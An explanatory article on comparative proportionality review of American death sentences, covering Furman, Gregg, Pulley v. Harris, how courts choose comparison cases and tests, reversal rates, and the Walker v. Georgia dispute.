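# Proportionality review of death sentences, and what makes a review body a real check

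## Why were courts told to check death sentences for excess?

In comparative proportionality review, an appeal court compares a death sentence with the sentences other people received for similar crimes and asks whether it is excessive by comparison. The practice is part of American state law. Georgia enacted the model statute in 1973, and other states copied it. By 1984 more than thirty states required some version of the review, according to Justice William Brennan's dissent in a U.S. Supreme Court case. States adopted it because the Court had concluded in 1972 that death sentences were falling on convicted people more or less at random, and legislatures that wanted to keep the penalty had to address that problem.

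### The stages of a capital case

Many murders are death-eligible, meaning that their facts would legally permit a death sentence, but the prosecutor decides whether to seek one and may accept a guilty plea to something less. If the case goes to trial as a capital case, the jury first decides only whether the defendant is guilty. It can rule out a death sentence at this stage by convicting on a lesser charge. A conviction for the capital crime leads to a separate hearing, the penalty phase, to decide the sentence.

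In the penalty phase, lawyers argue mostly about aggravating and mitigating circumstances. An aggravating circumstance is a fact that the law treats as making the crime worse. Georgia's 1973 statute lists ten, including killing for money, killing a police officer on duty and killing in the course of another capital felony. The jury must find at least one of them beyond a reasonable doubt before it may impose death for murder. A mitigating circumstance is anything about the crime or the defendant that is a reason for mercy, such as youth. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gregg v. Georgia* gives childhood abuse as another example. No formula converts these findings into a sentence. A Georgia jury that has found several aggravating circumstances can still choose life without citing any mitigating circumstance.

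Troy Gregg's case, which became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), went through all of these stages. In November 1973 Gregg shot and robbed two men who had given him and a companion a lift. He claimed self-defense, but the jury convicted him on two counts of murder and two of armed robbery, then also a capital crime in Georgia. Neither side offered new evidence in the penalty phase. The judge asked the jury to consider three aggravating circumstances. The jury found that Gregg had killed during another capital felony and that he had killed for money and a car, but did not find the third circumstance. It returned a death sentence on every count.

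Georgia's supreme court then automatically reviews the death sentence. In Gregg's case the court upheld both death sentences for murder and threw out both for armed robbery, partly because Georgia juries had rarely imposed death for that crime. After the courts have finished, Georgia's pardons board can still commute the sentence, which is a form of executive clemency.

### Furman and the complaint about pattern

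Before 1972, juries had far less to guide them. A Georgia jury that convicted someone of murder chose between death and life imprisonment with no list of circumstances to consult. In 1971, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed states to leave this choice to juries without any standards (Johnson, Blume and Major, *Proportionality as the New Innocence*, 2023).

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court changed course in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). The case concerned three men whom juries had sentenced to death, one for murder and two for rape. Furman had fatally shot a householder who found him breaking in. In a one-paragraph joint ruling, the Court held by five votes to four that carrying out these sentences would breach the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. The decision struck down the existing statutes, but because the five justices in the majority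 each wrote separately, it did not settle what would make a new one acceptable.

Two of the five, Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, thought the death penalty unconstitutional in all circumstances. The narrower opinions of Potter Stewart and Byron White mattered more because the Court later treated them as the holding. Stewart called the sentences "cruel and unusual in the same way that being struck by lightning" is, because of all the people convicted of rape and murder in those years, many of them just as bad, only a random handful had been sentenced to death. White argued that juries imposed the penalty so seldom that it no longer deterred anyone, and he could see "no meaningful basis for distinguishing the few cases in which it is imposed" from the rest. He admitted that he could not prove this from the figures and was relying on ten years of reading hundreds of capital cases.

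White also conceded that the people executed might deserve their sentences. Like Stewart, he objected to the pattern across cases. A judge cannot see that pattern by reading a single trial record, however carefully, so if *Furman* was right about the problem, someone has to compare cases.

### The Georgia statute and its three questions

Congress and at least 35 states passed new death penalty laws within four years. Johnson and colleagues sort the state laws into two types. Some legislatures tried to abolish discretion by making death mandatory for certain crimes. Others kept the jury's discretion but guided it with a separate penalty phase and lists of aggravating circumstances, and added an automatic appeal. On July 2, 1976, the Supreme Court struck down the mandatory laws of North Carolina and Louisiana and upheld the guided-discretion laws of Georgia, Florida and Texas.

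Georgia's instructions to its own supreme court stand in section 17-10-35 of the Georgia Code, *Review of death sentences by Supreme Court* (2018). In every death case the court must determine:

1. whether passion, prejudice or any other arbitrary factor influenced the sentence;
2. whether the evidence supports the aggravating circumstance that the jury or judge found (cases of treason and aircraft hijacking are exempt);
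3. whether the sentence is "excessive or disproportionate to the penalty imposed in similar cases", a comparison that has to take in the defendant as well as the crime.

Judges can answer the questions about prejudice and evidence largely from the trial record, but they have to look outside it to compare the sentence with similar cases. Of the three questions, only this comparison directly addresses what Stewart and White had complained about.

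The legislature set out a procedure for this review. The trial judge fills in a questionnaire, which in 1976 ran to six and a half pages and covered the quality of the defense lawyer, any part race had played in the trial, and any lingering doubt about guilt. The court collects the records of capital cases since 1970 that ended in a death sentence, and the statute pays for staff to help. The court's decision must name the similar cases it considered. The court may affirm the sentence or set it aside and send the case back for resentencing. Prisoners cannot waive the review. When a man named Patillo wrote to ask that his appeal "be stopped", the Georgia court held that it had to review his sentence anyway. But the section does not define "similar" or set a figure for how rare a sentence must be before it counts as excessive, so the judges had to work out both themselves.

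In *Gregg* the Supreme Court approved the whole arrangement by seven votes to two. In the lead opinion, Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens relied mainly on the separate penalty phase and the aggravating circumstances, and described the automatic appeal as "an important additional safeguard". They thought the comparison "substantially eliminates the possibility" that an "aberrant jury" could sentence someone to death. If juries generally stopped imposing death for some kind of murder, they expected the appeal to protect the occasional defendant who still received it.

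They had little evidence for so large a prediction. They observed that the Georgia court had reduced one death sentence for rape as excessive, and had set aside on the same ground every death sentence for armed robbery that came before it. But none of these sentences was for murder, and almost all future cases would be murder cases. White, writing for himself and two others, was more guarded. He reasoned that Georgia's system would catch arbitrary sentences if the state supreme court properly performed the task the statute gave it. He voted to uphold because Gregg had not shown that the court was failing to do so.

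### Two meanings of "proportionality"

A sentence can be disproportionate in two ways. Inherent proportionality concerns whether a punishment is in itself too severe for the crime or the offender. Comparative proportionality concerns whether a defendant was punished much more harshly than others who did much the same thing, assuming the punishment is not inherently too severe.

Two Georgia rape cases show the difference between comparative and inherent judgments. In 1974 the state's supreme court reduced Coley's death sentence to life imprisonment because Georgia juries had been choosing life in similar cases. This comparative judgment spared Coley but left death available as a penalty for rape. In 1977, in *Coker v. Georgia*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that death is too severe a penalty for the rape of an adult woman. This inherent judgment ended the practice in every state. The Court has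 since made similar rulings barring the death penalty for juveniles and people with intellectual disabilities.

The separation is not complete, because judges deciding whether a punishment is inherently excessive also look at how other crimes are punished and what other states do. Paternoster and Kazyaka, in *An Examination of Comparatively Excessive Death Sentences in South Carolina 1979-1987*, use "absolute" proportionality for questions about the individual's own culpability, and distinguish a failure of that kind from a failure of consistency. The distinction matters in practice because inherent limits apply by category. They offer little to an adult of ordinary intelligence who has committed a death-eligible murder, so the main way left to argue that the death sentence was excessive is to compare the case with others.

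### Pulley v. Harris

Robert Harris was sentenced to death in California, whose statute did not require courts to compare a death sentence with other cases. He argued that the federal Constitution did, and with his later petitions he filed an affidavit identifying similar California cases that had not ended in a death sentence. The state courts and a federal trial court rejected his argument. A federal appeals court agreed with him and gave the California Supreme Court 120 days to make the comparison, or the death sentence would be lifted.

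The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Pulley v. Harris* (1984). Justice White, writing for the Court, reasoned that approving a statute with comparative review did not mean every statute must include it. When the lead opinion in *Gregg* summed up what an adequate system needs, it listed guidance, information and a separate penalty phase, but not comparison. The Court had also upheld the Texas statute, which had no comparative review, on the same day as *Gregg*, so ruling for Harris would in effect have overruled the Texas decision.

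That argument from precedent is solid. White then turned to California's other safeguards. The jury had to find at least one "special circumstance", a fact that makes a defendant eligible for a death sentence. The trial judge had to reweigh the evidence and give reasons on the record, and an appeal followed automatically. White left open that some system might be "so lacking in other checks on arbitrariness" that it would need comparative review, but he concluded that California's did not. "Any capital sentencing scheme may occasionally produce aberrational outcomes," he wrote, but he considered these far from the systemic failure in *Furman*. Eight years earlier, the Court had praised comparative review because it would all but eliminate death sentences imposed by an aberrant jury, but it now allowed a state to omit that review even if some aberrant sentences resulted.

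Stevens agreed with the outcome but insisted that some form of meaningful appellate review was indispensable. Brennan, joined by Marshall, dissented. He argued that comparative review removes "some, if only a small part" of the irrationality in death sentencing, and cited decisions from several states that had vacated death sentences after such a review. He also pointed out that California already required officials to check most other felony sentences for disparity with similar cases, but not death sentences such as Harris's.

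Brennan's stronger objection was that the Court had examined California's procedures on paper without asking how the death penalty actually worked there. The lead opinion in *Gregg* took the same approach, finding that Georgia's procedures "on their face" seemed to meet the concerns of *Furman*. The Court did not test in either case whether comparative review catches excessive sentences.

After *Pulley*, each state could keep, weaken or drop the review. Johnson and colleagues, who want it revived, argue that most states gutted or abolished it and that most of what survives is "virtually meaningless".

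### What a low reversal rate can mean

Their charge rests on a distinction between substantive review, which would change the outcome if the decision were excessive, and formal review, which follows the required steps but would leave an excessive decision standing. The two can look identical from outside, because a Georgia court doing either will receive the trial judge's questionnaire, answer the three statutory questions, name some similar cases and, most of the time, affirm.

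The obvious place to look for that difference is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer sets aside. It has to be the rate for excess in particular. California's supreme court had reversed many death sentences by 1984, and a footnote in *Pulley* records that it had never done so because a sentence was disproportionate to those in similar cases. Even the right rate is ambiguous, though. Suppose that the reviewer never overturns a sentence that is not excessive. Then

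reversal rate = share of sentences that are excessive × share of excessive sentences that the reviewer catches.

A court that almost never finds a death sentence disproportionate may be reviewing the work of careful prosecutors and juries who rarely go too far, or it may not be looking for excess. Its record of affirmances cannot show which. A court that sets aside one death sentence in a hundred as excessive has the same 1 percent rate whether that sentence was the only excessive one or one of twenty, with the other nineteen affirmed.

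## How does a court compare one death sentence with others?

*Capital Punishment, Proportionality Review, and Claims of Fairness* (Kaufman-Osborn, 2004) divides the comparison with similar cases into three steps. The court first chooses a comparison universe, meaning all the cases from which it may draw comparisons. It then selects from that universe a pool of cases it will treat as similar to the one under review. Finally, it applies a test to decide whether the sentence is excessive compared with the pool. A fault in an early step carries through to the later ones, so a seemingly administrative decision, such as which files the court keeps, can strongly influence whether a death sentence stands.

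### The comparison universe

The narrowest universe of comparison cases includes only those that ended in a death sentence, or only those in which the death sentence survived appeal. South Carolina's supreme court adopted it in 1982. The judges thought that a trial court's findings of fact clearly separate death cases from all others, and that to look beyond death cases would be to "enter a realm of pure conjecture". Nebraska's supreme court at first compared death sentences with all first-degree murder convictions, but in 1986 it also limited the comparison to death sentences. According to *Creating Meaningful Proportionality Review* (Jedlicka, 2025), the Nebraska judges argued that they could not know which aggravating circumstances were present in a case unless the sentence was death. They also feared that for nearly every death sentence someone could find a similar murderer serving life,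 so the wider comparison would in effect repeal the death penalty.

The fear that a single life sentence in a similar case might be enough to overturn a death sentence has some basis in Nebraska, whose statute, read literally, allows no sentence greater than those in similar cases. The fear is much weaker where the statute uses Georgia's wording, "excessive or disproportionate", because a court can find many life sentences in similar cases and still conclude that death was not disproportionate.

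Among the thirteen states that still require proportionality review by statute, the most common approach is to compare a death sentence only with other death sentences. Jedlicka lists Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska and Ohio as states that do this. South Carolina used to, but its supreme court held in 2022 that the statute does not limit the comparison to death cases. The court also observed that appeals in cases that ended in life sentences had become common enough to provide the records needed for comparison.

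In *State v. Marshall* (1992), the Supreme Court of New Jersey made an often-quoted objection to the narrow universe, which includes only death sentences. The court imagined that prosecutors try 100 robbery murders as capital crimes, and that juries convict all 100 defendants but sentence only one to death. A court that looks only at death sentences would leave out the other 99 cases, even though those life sentences are the whole reason to think the one death sentence excessive. The New Jersey court considered it "self-evident" that the universe must include at least every case that reached a penalty phase.

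Delaware's court had taken the same view, calling it "inherently fair, logical and necessary" to compare a death sentence with every case that had a capital sentencing hearing, whatever the outcome. Missouri's judges agreed in 1982 that comparing only death sentences would leave the inquiry "unduly slanted", though Missouri has since switched to doing that. Montana, South Dakota and Tennessee now use all cases that reached a penalty phase. The Montana court's practical reason is that a trial produces a record of aggravating and mitigating circumstances only when the prosecutor seeks death. South Dakota's judges reason that the review should show what other juries and judges did when they could choose between life and death, which they can do only in a penalty phase.

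The New Jersey court then supposed that prosecutors, instead of juries, had spared the other 99 defendants by not seeking death and convicting them of non-capital murder. The penalty-phase universe would contain only one robbery murder, which ended in a death sentence. The condemned man would be just as unlucky as before, but a court that studied only penalty phases could not detect that a prosecutor had singled him out. For this reason the court adopted a universe of all clearly death-eligible homicides, whether or not the prosecutor had sought death. It also wanted to know whether the race of the victim affected which cases went to a penalty phase, which required comparing those cases with the ones that did not.

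In the 1970s, Georgia's court compared death sentences with murder cases in which the defendant had appealed, reasoning that these made up "a sufficient cross section". Baldus, Pulaski and Woodworth (1983), in *Comparative Review of Death Sentences*, object that this pool overstates how often murder cases end in a death sentence, because every death sentence goes to the court automatically, while a life sentence gets there only if the defendant appeals. Some of the court's opinions also suggest that it counted only cases with a penalty phase. In Baldus and colleagues' study of Georgia cases, about two-thirds of the defendants whom juries convicted of murder never had one, because the prosecutor did not seek death or the judge took the question away from the jury.

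### What a wide universe costs

To build its universe, New Jersey's court appointed Baldus as special master, an outside expert who gathers evidence for a court. He began with the 3,200 homicides committed in the state since August 1982. Removing juvenile defendants, deaths by car, acquittals and other cases that clearly could not qualify left 1,496. Baldus and his staff then consulted presentence reports, court records and trial lawyers. If the prosecutor had not sought death, they counted a case as clearly death-eligible only on strong evidence that the defendant intended to kill, that he did the killing himself or paid for it, and that at least one statutory aggravating factor was present. They finished with 246 cases, of which 132 had gone to a penalty phase and 114 had not, so a universe limited to penalty-phase cases would have left out nearly half.

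But they also set aside 250 cases as questionable, more than they kept. The number of cases that can't be reliably classified is the wide universe's most serious weakness. A prosecutor who is not seeking death may never present evidence of an aggravating circumstance in court, so whoever classifies the case years later has to guess from a thin record. Prosecutors could fill some of the gaps, but in New Jersey neither the attorney general's office nor the county prosecutors' association responded to requests for information about particular cases. The work is also slow and, as Kaufman-Osborn stresses, very expensive.

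Another objection is constitutional. If judges count a murder as death-eligible when the prosecutor declined to treat it as capital, they may be second-guessing a decision that belongs to the executive branch. New Jersey's attorney general made this argument in *Marshall*. The court replied that comparing a death sentence with a life sentence from another penalty phase, or with a case in which the prosecutor never sought death, does not imply that the other jury or the prosecutor was wrong. The court needs only the fact that the outcomes differed. That is a good answer about outcomes, but it does not cover the earlier judgment that the other case was death-eligible, which requires judges to substitute their own reading of the facts for the prosecutor's.

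The National Center for State Courts' *Proportionality Review Project* (1984) offered a compromise. The Center, which does research for state courts, had a federal grant to design a review system that any state could adapt. The project's task force, which included capital lawyers and court staff, recommended a minimum universe of comparison cases (the manual calls it a "pool") made up of every case in which the indictment included a death-eligible charge and the defendant was convicted of a homicide. In most states that means everyone charged with first-degree murder and convicted of murder or manslaughter, including those who pleaded guilty. Because the charge determines which cases are included, nobody has to reconstruct eligibility from old files. But the pool omits murders for which the prosecutor never brought a capital charge, so the manual suggests that states worried about prosecutors'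 discretion include all murder indictments. The task force would also exclude any case in which a court had reversed the conviction or sentence, because no one can tell how the error affected the jury's choice.

The recommendation was not binding, and the manual includes a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the Center's. At the time, 22 states had defined a universe of cases for comparison, and 14 of them included cases that had not ended in a death sentence. Jedlicka now sorts 12 states by universe, and six of them include such cases.

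### The pool of similar cases

Once a court has a universe of cases, it still has to decide which ones resemble the case on appeal. Matching on all the facts fails because no two murders are the same. Kaufman-Osborn cites a 1984 South Carolina decision in which the judges, "lacking precisely identical cases", still said they were convinced that the death sentences before them were not excessive. Other courts have used very broad classes. Mississippi's has treated all robbery murders as similar, and Virginia's has done the same with all killings for hire. A class that broad supplies plenty of cases, but it groups a panicked shooting in a shop with a planned execution of the staff.

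A court can instead match cases on a few salient facts. Baldus and colleagues give an example with four: the defendant killed one victim, did so during an armed robbery, acted without apparent provocation, and had no criminal record. The Center's prototype let a court pick up to six features, three aggravating and three mitigating, and search for cases that shared them, either on a microcomputer or by sorting punch cards. The example in the manual is an intoxicated 20-year-old with no record of violence who has killed two people in a robbery, one of them a police officer. The program would list the earlier cases that shared one or more of the chosen features and count how many had ended in death sentences and how many in life sentences. The user could then try other combinations.

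Matching cases on more features makes them more alike but leaves fewer to compare. Six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so even New Jersey's 246 cases would average fewer than four per combination. The manual acknowledges that strict factual matching rarely produces enough cases for a meaningful review, even in states with many death-eligible murders.

Someone also has to decide which facts count, and judges' intuitions are an unreliable guide. The manual describes a trial judge who supposed that juries would almost always impose death for a murder committed while burgling a home. A federal court searched the state's homicide cases for such murders with substantial mitigating circumstances and no additional aggravating ones, and found none that had ended in a death sentence. Relying on the aggravating circumstances listed in the statute avoids this guesswork,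 but it does not separate the death cases from the rest, because most murders with a listed circumstance end in a lesser sentence. Most statutes also omit facts that influence juries, such as how many people the defendant killed.

Mitigating evidence is even harder to compare. Defendants may offer any they think relevant, from the death of a parent in childhood to the recent loss of a job, and jurors need not agree about which of it matters or explain what moved them. Kaufman-Osborn calls the attempt to sort such evidence into countable categories "a fool's errand". But the statutes require courts to consider the defendant as well as the crime, so a court that leaves this evidence out does only half of the required comparison.

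A culpability index deals with small pools by giving up on factual likeness. Analysts give each feature of a case a weight, positive if it aggravates and negative if it mitigates, and add the weights together:

culpability score = sum of the weights of all the features present in the case.

The court then treats cases as similar if their scores are close to that of the case under review. Suppose, using invented weights, that a second victim adds 3 points and killing an elderly person slowly and painfully also adds 3. A double shooting and a single drawn-out killing would then have the same score, so each would be in the other's comparison pool. Baldus and colleagues use a very similar pair as an example of cases that a court might view as equally culpable.

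The weights can come from the judges' deliberation or from a statistical analysis of which features went with past death sentences. Statistical weights reflect whatever influenced juries, whether or not it should have. The Center's manual gives the example of a state in which every convicted murderer with red hair receives the death penalty. An index fitted to that state's cases would give red hair a large positive weight, and every sentence would look consistent. Analysts can remove red hair, or race, but they are then deciding which influences are legitimate, and they cannot determine that from the data. Kaufman-Osborn points out that a single average weight also conceals disagreement between juries, since one may think drug use makes a murder less excusable while another regards it as a reason for mercy.

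The manual therefore treats every numerical method as a way of narrowing the search. Someone still has to read the case summaries and decide whether the death case really differs from the life cases it is compared with. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of Proportionality Review Procedures of Death Penalty Cases* (1985) judged the Center's system sound after site visits and interviews in Louisiana, New Jersey and South Dakota. None of those states' courts used the system during the evaluation, so this finding applies only to its design.

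### The two tests

Under the precedent-seeking test, a court asks whether the sentence fits those in earlier similar cases. The judges weigh the aggravating and mitigating circumstances, form a view on whether death was appropriate, and cite one or more similar cases that ended in the sentence they favor, whether death or life. Lawyers ordinarily reason from case to case in this way, and the method lets judges consider the details of a defendant's history.

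The precedent-seeking approach is also very easy to satisfy. Baldus and colleagues observe that a court using it will be content with one or two suitable benchmarks. If the New Jersey hypothetical included a single earlier robbery murder that ended in a death sentence, the court would have its benchmark, whatever happened to the other 99 defendants. Once the court affirms the new sentence, it can use that sentence as a precedent for the next one. Kaufman-Osborn worries that this can produce a chain of arbitrary sentences, each justified by the one before.

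Tennessee's supreme court describes its method as precedent-seeking, and it compares death sentences with penalty-phase cases that ended in life sentences as well as those that ended in death. Kaufman-Osborn's claim that the method assumes a comparison pool of affirmed death sentences is therefore too strong. But the method has no rule for how much the life cases count, so a judge who wants to affirm can distinguish them one at a time.

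The frequency test asks what share of similar cases ended in a death sentence:

frequency = death sentences in the pool ÷ all cases in the pool.

In both versions of the New Jersey hypothetical, the death-sentencing rate among similar cases is 1 percent if the universe of compared cases includes the other 99. Baldus and colleagues regard comparing by frequency as the only true form of comparative review, because a sentence is excessive by comparison when people in similar cases usually receive a lesser sentence. A court cannot establish what usually happens from one or two matching precedents.

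A court using the frequency test needs a cut-off, and the statutes do not supply one. Kaufman-Osborn suggests that 33 percent might be enough if the aim is only to catch freak sentences, while a court that insists on death being the general practice might require 75 percent. The result also depends on how a court uses the word "generally". Georgia's court once promised to affirm a death sentence only if juries had generally imposed death in similar cases. Maryland's court asked instead whether similar defendants generally received a lesser sentence. If juries have split evenly, a court would set the sentence aside under Georgia's formula but uphold it under Maryland's. In *Marshall* the New Jersey court quoted Maryland's formula and declined to require anything like unanimity among juries, a requirement it thought belonged to the question of inherent proportionality.

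A court cannot derive a threshold percentage from the purpose of the death penalty either. If the purpose is deterrence, juries have to impose death often enough in some class of murder to deter anyone, and if it is retribution, regularity matters less. The Center's manual reports from early research that murders seem to fall into three bands. Juries impose death as often as four times in five in the most extreme cases, and perhaps once in forty or fifty in a large class of others. A court can deal with either of these bands fairly easily. In the middle band, juries impose death in somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths of cases, which is too often to call a sentence aberrant immediately and too rarely to call it regular.

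The percentages are unstable when the pool of similar cases is small. One death sentence in three similar cases is 33 percent, and one more life sentence lowers that to 25. Choosing a cut-off is a deeper problem. A court that fixes one in advance can be accused of sentencing by formula, when the Constitution requires attention to the individual. Without a fixed cut-off, judges can pick whichever frequency supports a result they have already reached. New Jersey's court compromised in *State of New Jersey v. David Loftin* (1999), where it still used frequency analysis, despite acknowledged deficiencies, as a supplement to precedent-seeking review.

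### How the universe can settle the result

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on which cases the court chooses for comparison. Suppose a state has 200 death-eligible robbery murders that all count as similar. Prosecutors take 40 of them to a penalty phase, and juries return 10 death sentences. The state's supreme court is now reviewing one of those 10.

| Comparison universe | Similar cases | Death sentences | Frequency |
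|---|---|---|---|
| Death sentences only | 10 | 10 | 100 percent |
| All penalty-phase cases | 40 | 10 | 25 percent |
| All death-eligible cases | 200 | 10 | 5 percent |

The crimes and the sentences are the same in every row. With a cut-off of 10 percent, the court would uphold the sentence if it looked at penalty-phase cases and set it aside if it looked at all death-eligible ones. With Kaufman-Osborn's lower figure of 33 percent, it would set the sentence aside in both of those universes and uphold it only when comparing it with other death sentences. A court that looks only at death sentences can never find a sentence excessive by the frequency test, because the frequency of death sentences in that universe is always 100 percent. A precedent-seeking court limited to the same universe is hardly better placed, because it has nine death sentences to cite for affirming and no life sentences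 to cite against.

The drop from 25 percent to 5 percent comes entirely from prosecutors:

share of eligible cases ending in death = share taken to a penalty phase × share of those in which the jury chooses death = 20 percent × 25 percent = 5 percent.

A penalty-phase universe includes only cases in which prosecutors sought death. It therefore reflects the 25 percent rate at which juries imposed death in those cases, but not the 20 percent rate at which prosecutors sought it. Its defenders can answer that prosecutors probably had reasons for not seeking death in the other 160 cases. If those murders were less serious, they were never truly similar, and the overall death-sentencing rate of 5 percent is misleadingly low. But Baldus's report to the New Jersey court found that prosecutors' choices partly reflect their predictions of what a jury would do. When a prosecutor does not seek death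 because a jury seems likely to choose life, that decision is some evidence of how the community regards that kind of murder. In any event, judges can settle whether the 160 cases are similar only by examining them when they select the pool, and a court that has excluded them from its universe does not have to do so.

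## How often do courts find a death sentence disproportionate, and why so rarely?

During the first two decades of comparative review, state appeal courts found about one death sentence in 26 disproportionate. The figure comes from a national count by Donald Wallace and Jonathan Sorensen, which Kaufman-Osborn cites. Between 1975 and April 1996, courts vacated 55 death sentences as disproportionate and affirmed 1,376:

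reversal rate = 55 ÷ (55 + 1,376) = 3.8 percent.

Neither number includes the death sentences that courts set aside for other reasons, such as trial error, which were much more common. The share of death sentences that were excessive was 3.8 percent if the courts caught all of them, and 19 percent if they caught one in five.

### Where the findings came from

A 1978 Georgia case shows the kind of disparity that courts did correct. Penny White's *Can Lightning Strike Twice?* (1999) describes how Jimmy Don Hall and James Smith robbed a liquor store, where Smith shot the clerk dead. Both men had prior convictions, and prosecutors relied on the same single aggravating circumstance against each. Smith was sentenced to life and Hall to death. The Georgia court vacated Hall's sentence as disproportionate. The comparison was easy because the two men had taken part in the same crime and the more culpable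 one had received the lighter sentence.

Courts that compared death sentences only with other death sentences very rarely found one disproportionate. Johnson and colleagues list seven states in this group: Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky, Mississippi, Nebraska, Ohio and South Carolina. Kentucky, Nebraska, Ohio and South Carolina had never found a sentence disproportionate. Arkansas had done so twice, but both times the judges also worried that prejudice had influenced the verdict. Alabama and Mississippi had made four findings between them, all in cases where a categorical rule would now bar the death penalty. One defendant was sixteen, one had an intellectual disability, and two had played too small a part in a killing that happened during another crime. The Alabama finding is also a doubtful example of comparison because, according to Penny White, the court sent the case back for a legal error,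 the trial judge's failure to consider three mitigating circumstances.

The Mississippi cases show that a court can find a death sentence disproportionate even when it compares the case only with other death cases. In 1987 the state's judges reduced a sentence because they had never affirmed death for anyone whose part in the crime was so minor. A court can make this kind of finding when the case before it resembles no earlier death case. Once it has affirmed one such sentence, though, the next defendant can no longer make the same argument.

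### The retreat after Pulley

Fewer states now require the comparison. Johnson and colleagues count 35 of 40 death-penalty states with some mandatory form of proportionality review after *Gregg*, and 16 in 2023. Other counts differ because they use different definitions. Penny White puts the earlier figure at 30 or more of 38 states. In 2004 Kaufman-Osborn counted 20 states that required the comparison by statute, and two more, Florida and Arkansas, where courts made it without a statutory requirement. Jedlicka's 2025 article lists 13 states that require it by statute. This does not mean that three states have dropped it since 2023, because the count of 16 covers any mandatory form of review.

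About half of the fall from 35 to 16 came from states that abolished the death penalty, which ended the review too. Most of the rest came from states that kept the penalty but dropped the review. Johnson and colleagues list eight states that repealed it in response to *Pulley*, and Florida's supreme court abandoned it in 2020. Nevada's legislature removed the comparison from its statute and left the court to decide only whether a sentence is excessive. Kaufman-Osborn notes that New Hampshire and New York, by contrast, adopted comparative review after *Pulley*, and that Tennessee repealed it in 1992 and reinstated it five years later.

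Several of the states that gave up the review had used it to set sentences aside. Arizona and Oklahoma had each found at least one sentence disproportionate, Arkansas two, Idaho three and Florida many. Kentucky, Nebraska, Ohio and South Carolina, which had never found one, kept the requirement. Wallace and Sorensen's count stops in 1996, but the national rate has probably fallen below 3.8 percent because states that had found sentences disproportionate no longer conduct the review, even if no individual court has become stricter or more lenient.

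### The argument over Walker v. Georgia

In May 1999 Artemus Walker and an accomplice went to Lynwood Gresham's house in Georgia to rob and kill him. Walker lured Gresham outside, stabbed him 12 times, and then tried to get into the house, which Gresham's wife and daughter had locked. A jury convicted Walker of murder, found five aggravating circumstances and sentenced him to death. The Georgia Supreme Court struck two of the circumstances because their wording didn't match the statute's, but it affirmed the sentence.

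The court's proportionality review was one paragraph long. It first concluded that Griffin's life sentence for the same murder did not make Walker's sentence disproportionate. In the paragraph's last sentence, the court compared Walker's case with those in an appendix, saying that each involved a deliberate plan to kill and a killing for gain. The appendix cited 21 cases, all of which had ended in a death sentence, but did not describe the facts of any of them.

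In October 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Walker's case. Justice Stevens (2008), in *Walker v. Georgia*, accepted that result because Walker had not raised his complaint in the state courts. But Stevens, who had helped write the lead opinion in *Gregg*, wrote separately to call the Georgia court's review "utterly perfunctory".

Stevens began with *Gregg*, in which the justices approved Georgia's system, assuming that the state court would look at similar defendants who had escaped the death penalty, since no meaningful comparison can leave them out. In *Zant v. Stephens* (1983), the justices asked the Georgia court how its system worked, and the Georgia judges answered that they compared death sentences with life sentences as well as with other death sentences. The justices again relied partly on that review when they upheld the death sentence in that case. Yet a 2005 law review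 note examined 55 capital cases that the Georgia court had reviewed between 1994 and 2004, and in all 55 the court had used only death sentences for comparison. Stevens thought this was not the review that Georgia had described. He also thought *Pulley* did not excuse the change, because the Court had meant only that states could design their systems differently, and comparison remained an important part of Georgia's.

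Stevens also cited very similar crimes that the Georgia court had left out, six in which juries had chosen life and four in which prosecutors had not sought death. He objected to the cases in the appendix because six of the 21 defendants had killed two people, while Walker had killed one. Walker is Black and Gresham was white, and Stevens thought this combination carried a special risk of arbitrary sentencing. He feared that a court that ignored life sentences would miss the influence of race. The trial judge's report, which Georgia law requires, was also missing, and the state court had not insisted on it.

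Justice Thomas (2008), in *Walker v. Georgia*, replied that Walker had received exactly the review that the Supreme Court had endorsed in *Gregg*, *Zant*, *Pulley* and *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). In *McCleskey* the justices had accepted a bare list of 13 cases as support for the Georgia court's conclusion, and Walker's list was longer. More fundamentally, Thomas argued, the Constitution does not require proportionality review in any form, so Georgia could not violate it by giving a thin version of a protection that only state law provided. He also pointed out that Stevens had already put forward his reading of *Gregg* and *Zant* in *Pulley*, and the majority had not adopted it.

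Thomas thought that *McCleskey* also defeated the argument about race. In that case, the Court had concluded that a statistical study of Georgia sentencing showed, at most, a discrepancy that appeared to correlate with race. It had also held that a defendant cannot prove a constitutional violation merely by pointing to similar defendants who were not sentenced to death. Thomas also did not accept that the Georgia court had stopped considering life sentences. He said that it had never announced such a change, that a court may consider cases it does not cite, and that it had considered Griffin's life sentence in Walker's case. He thought that the prediction in *Gregg* still held: if juries stopped imposing death for some kind of murder, the court would have no comparable death sentences to cite and would have to find the next one disproportionate.

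Stevens answered some of these points. McCleskey had not challenged the scope of the state court's comparison, so the Court had never really decided whether it was adequate. Griffin's life sentence was a poor comparison because the courts had found him intellectually disabled, which made him ineligible for the death penalty.

Thomas's argument on the federal question is strong, since *Pulley* plainly allows a state to skip comparing cases. He is less convincing about what the Georgia court did. Georgia's statute requires the court to name the similar cases it considered, so its failure to name a single life sentence in 55 cases is good evidence that it was not using life sentences for comparison. His last argument is also weak, because a court could go on citing old death sentences for years after juries had stopped imposing death for similar murders.

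None of this establishes that Walker's sentence was excessive. Stevens cited ten cases as examples and did not estimate how often planned killings for money lead to a death sentence. If most do, a thorough comparison would have reached the same result as the Georgia court's one-sentence review.

### A death sentence affirmed in Ohio in 2026

George Brinkman killed his friend Suzanne Taylor and her two daughters in their home in 2017. In *State v. Brinkman* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ohio affirmed his convictions and death sentences. Six of the seven justices agreed in full and one dissented in part, and the court set his execution for May 2030 (*Case Announcements*, August 20, 2026).

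Part of the opinion concerns Brinkman's mental health, which bears only on his own culpability. Ohio exempts people from the death penalty if one of four conditions, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, significantly impaired them at the time of the crime. According to Court News Ohio's *Court Upholds Death Penalty for Triple Homicide*, Brinkman's diagnoses included major depressive disorder but none of the four, so the exemption did not apply automatically.

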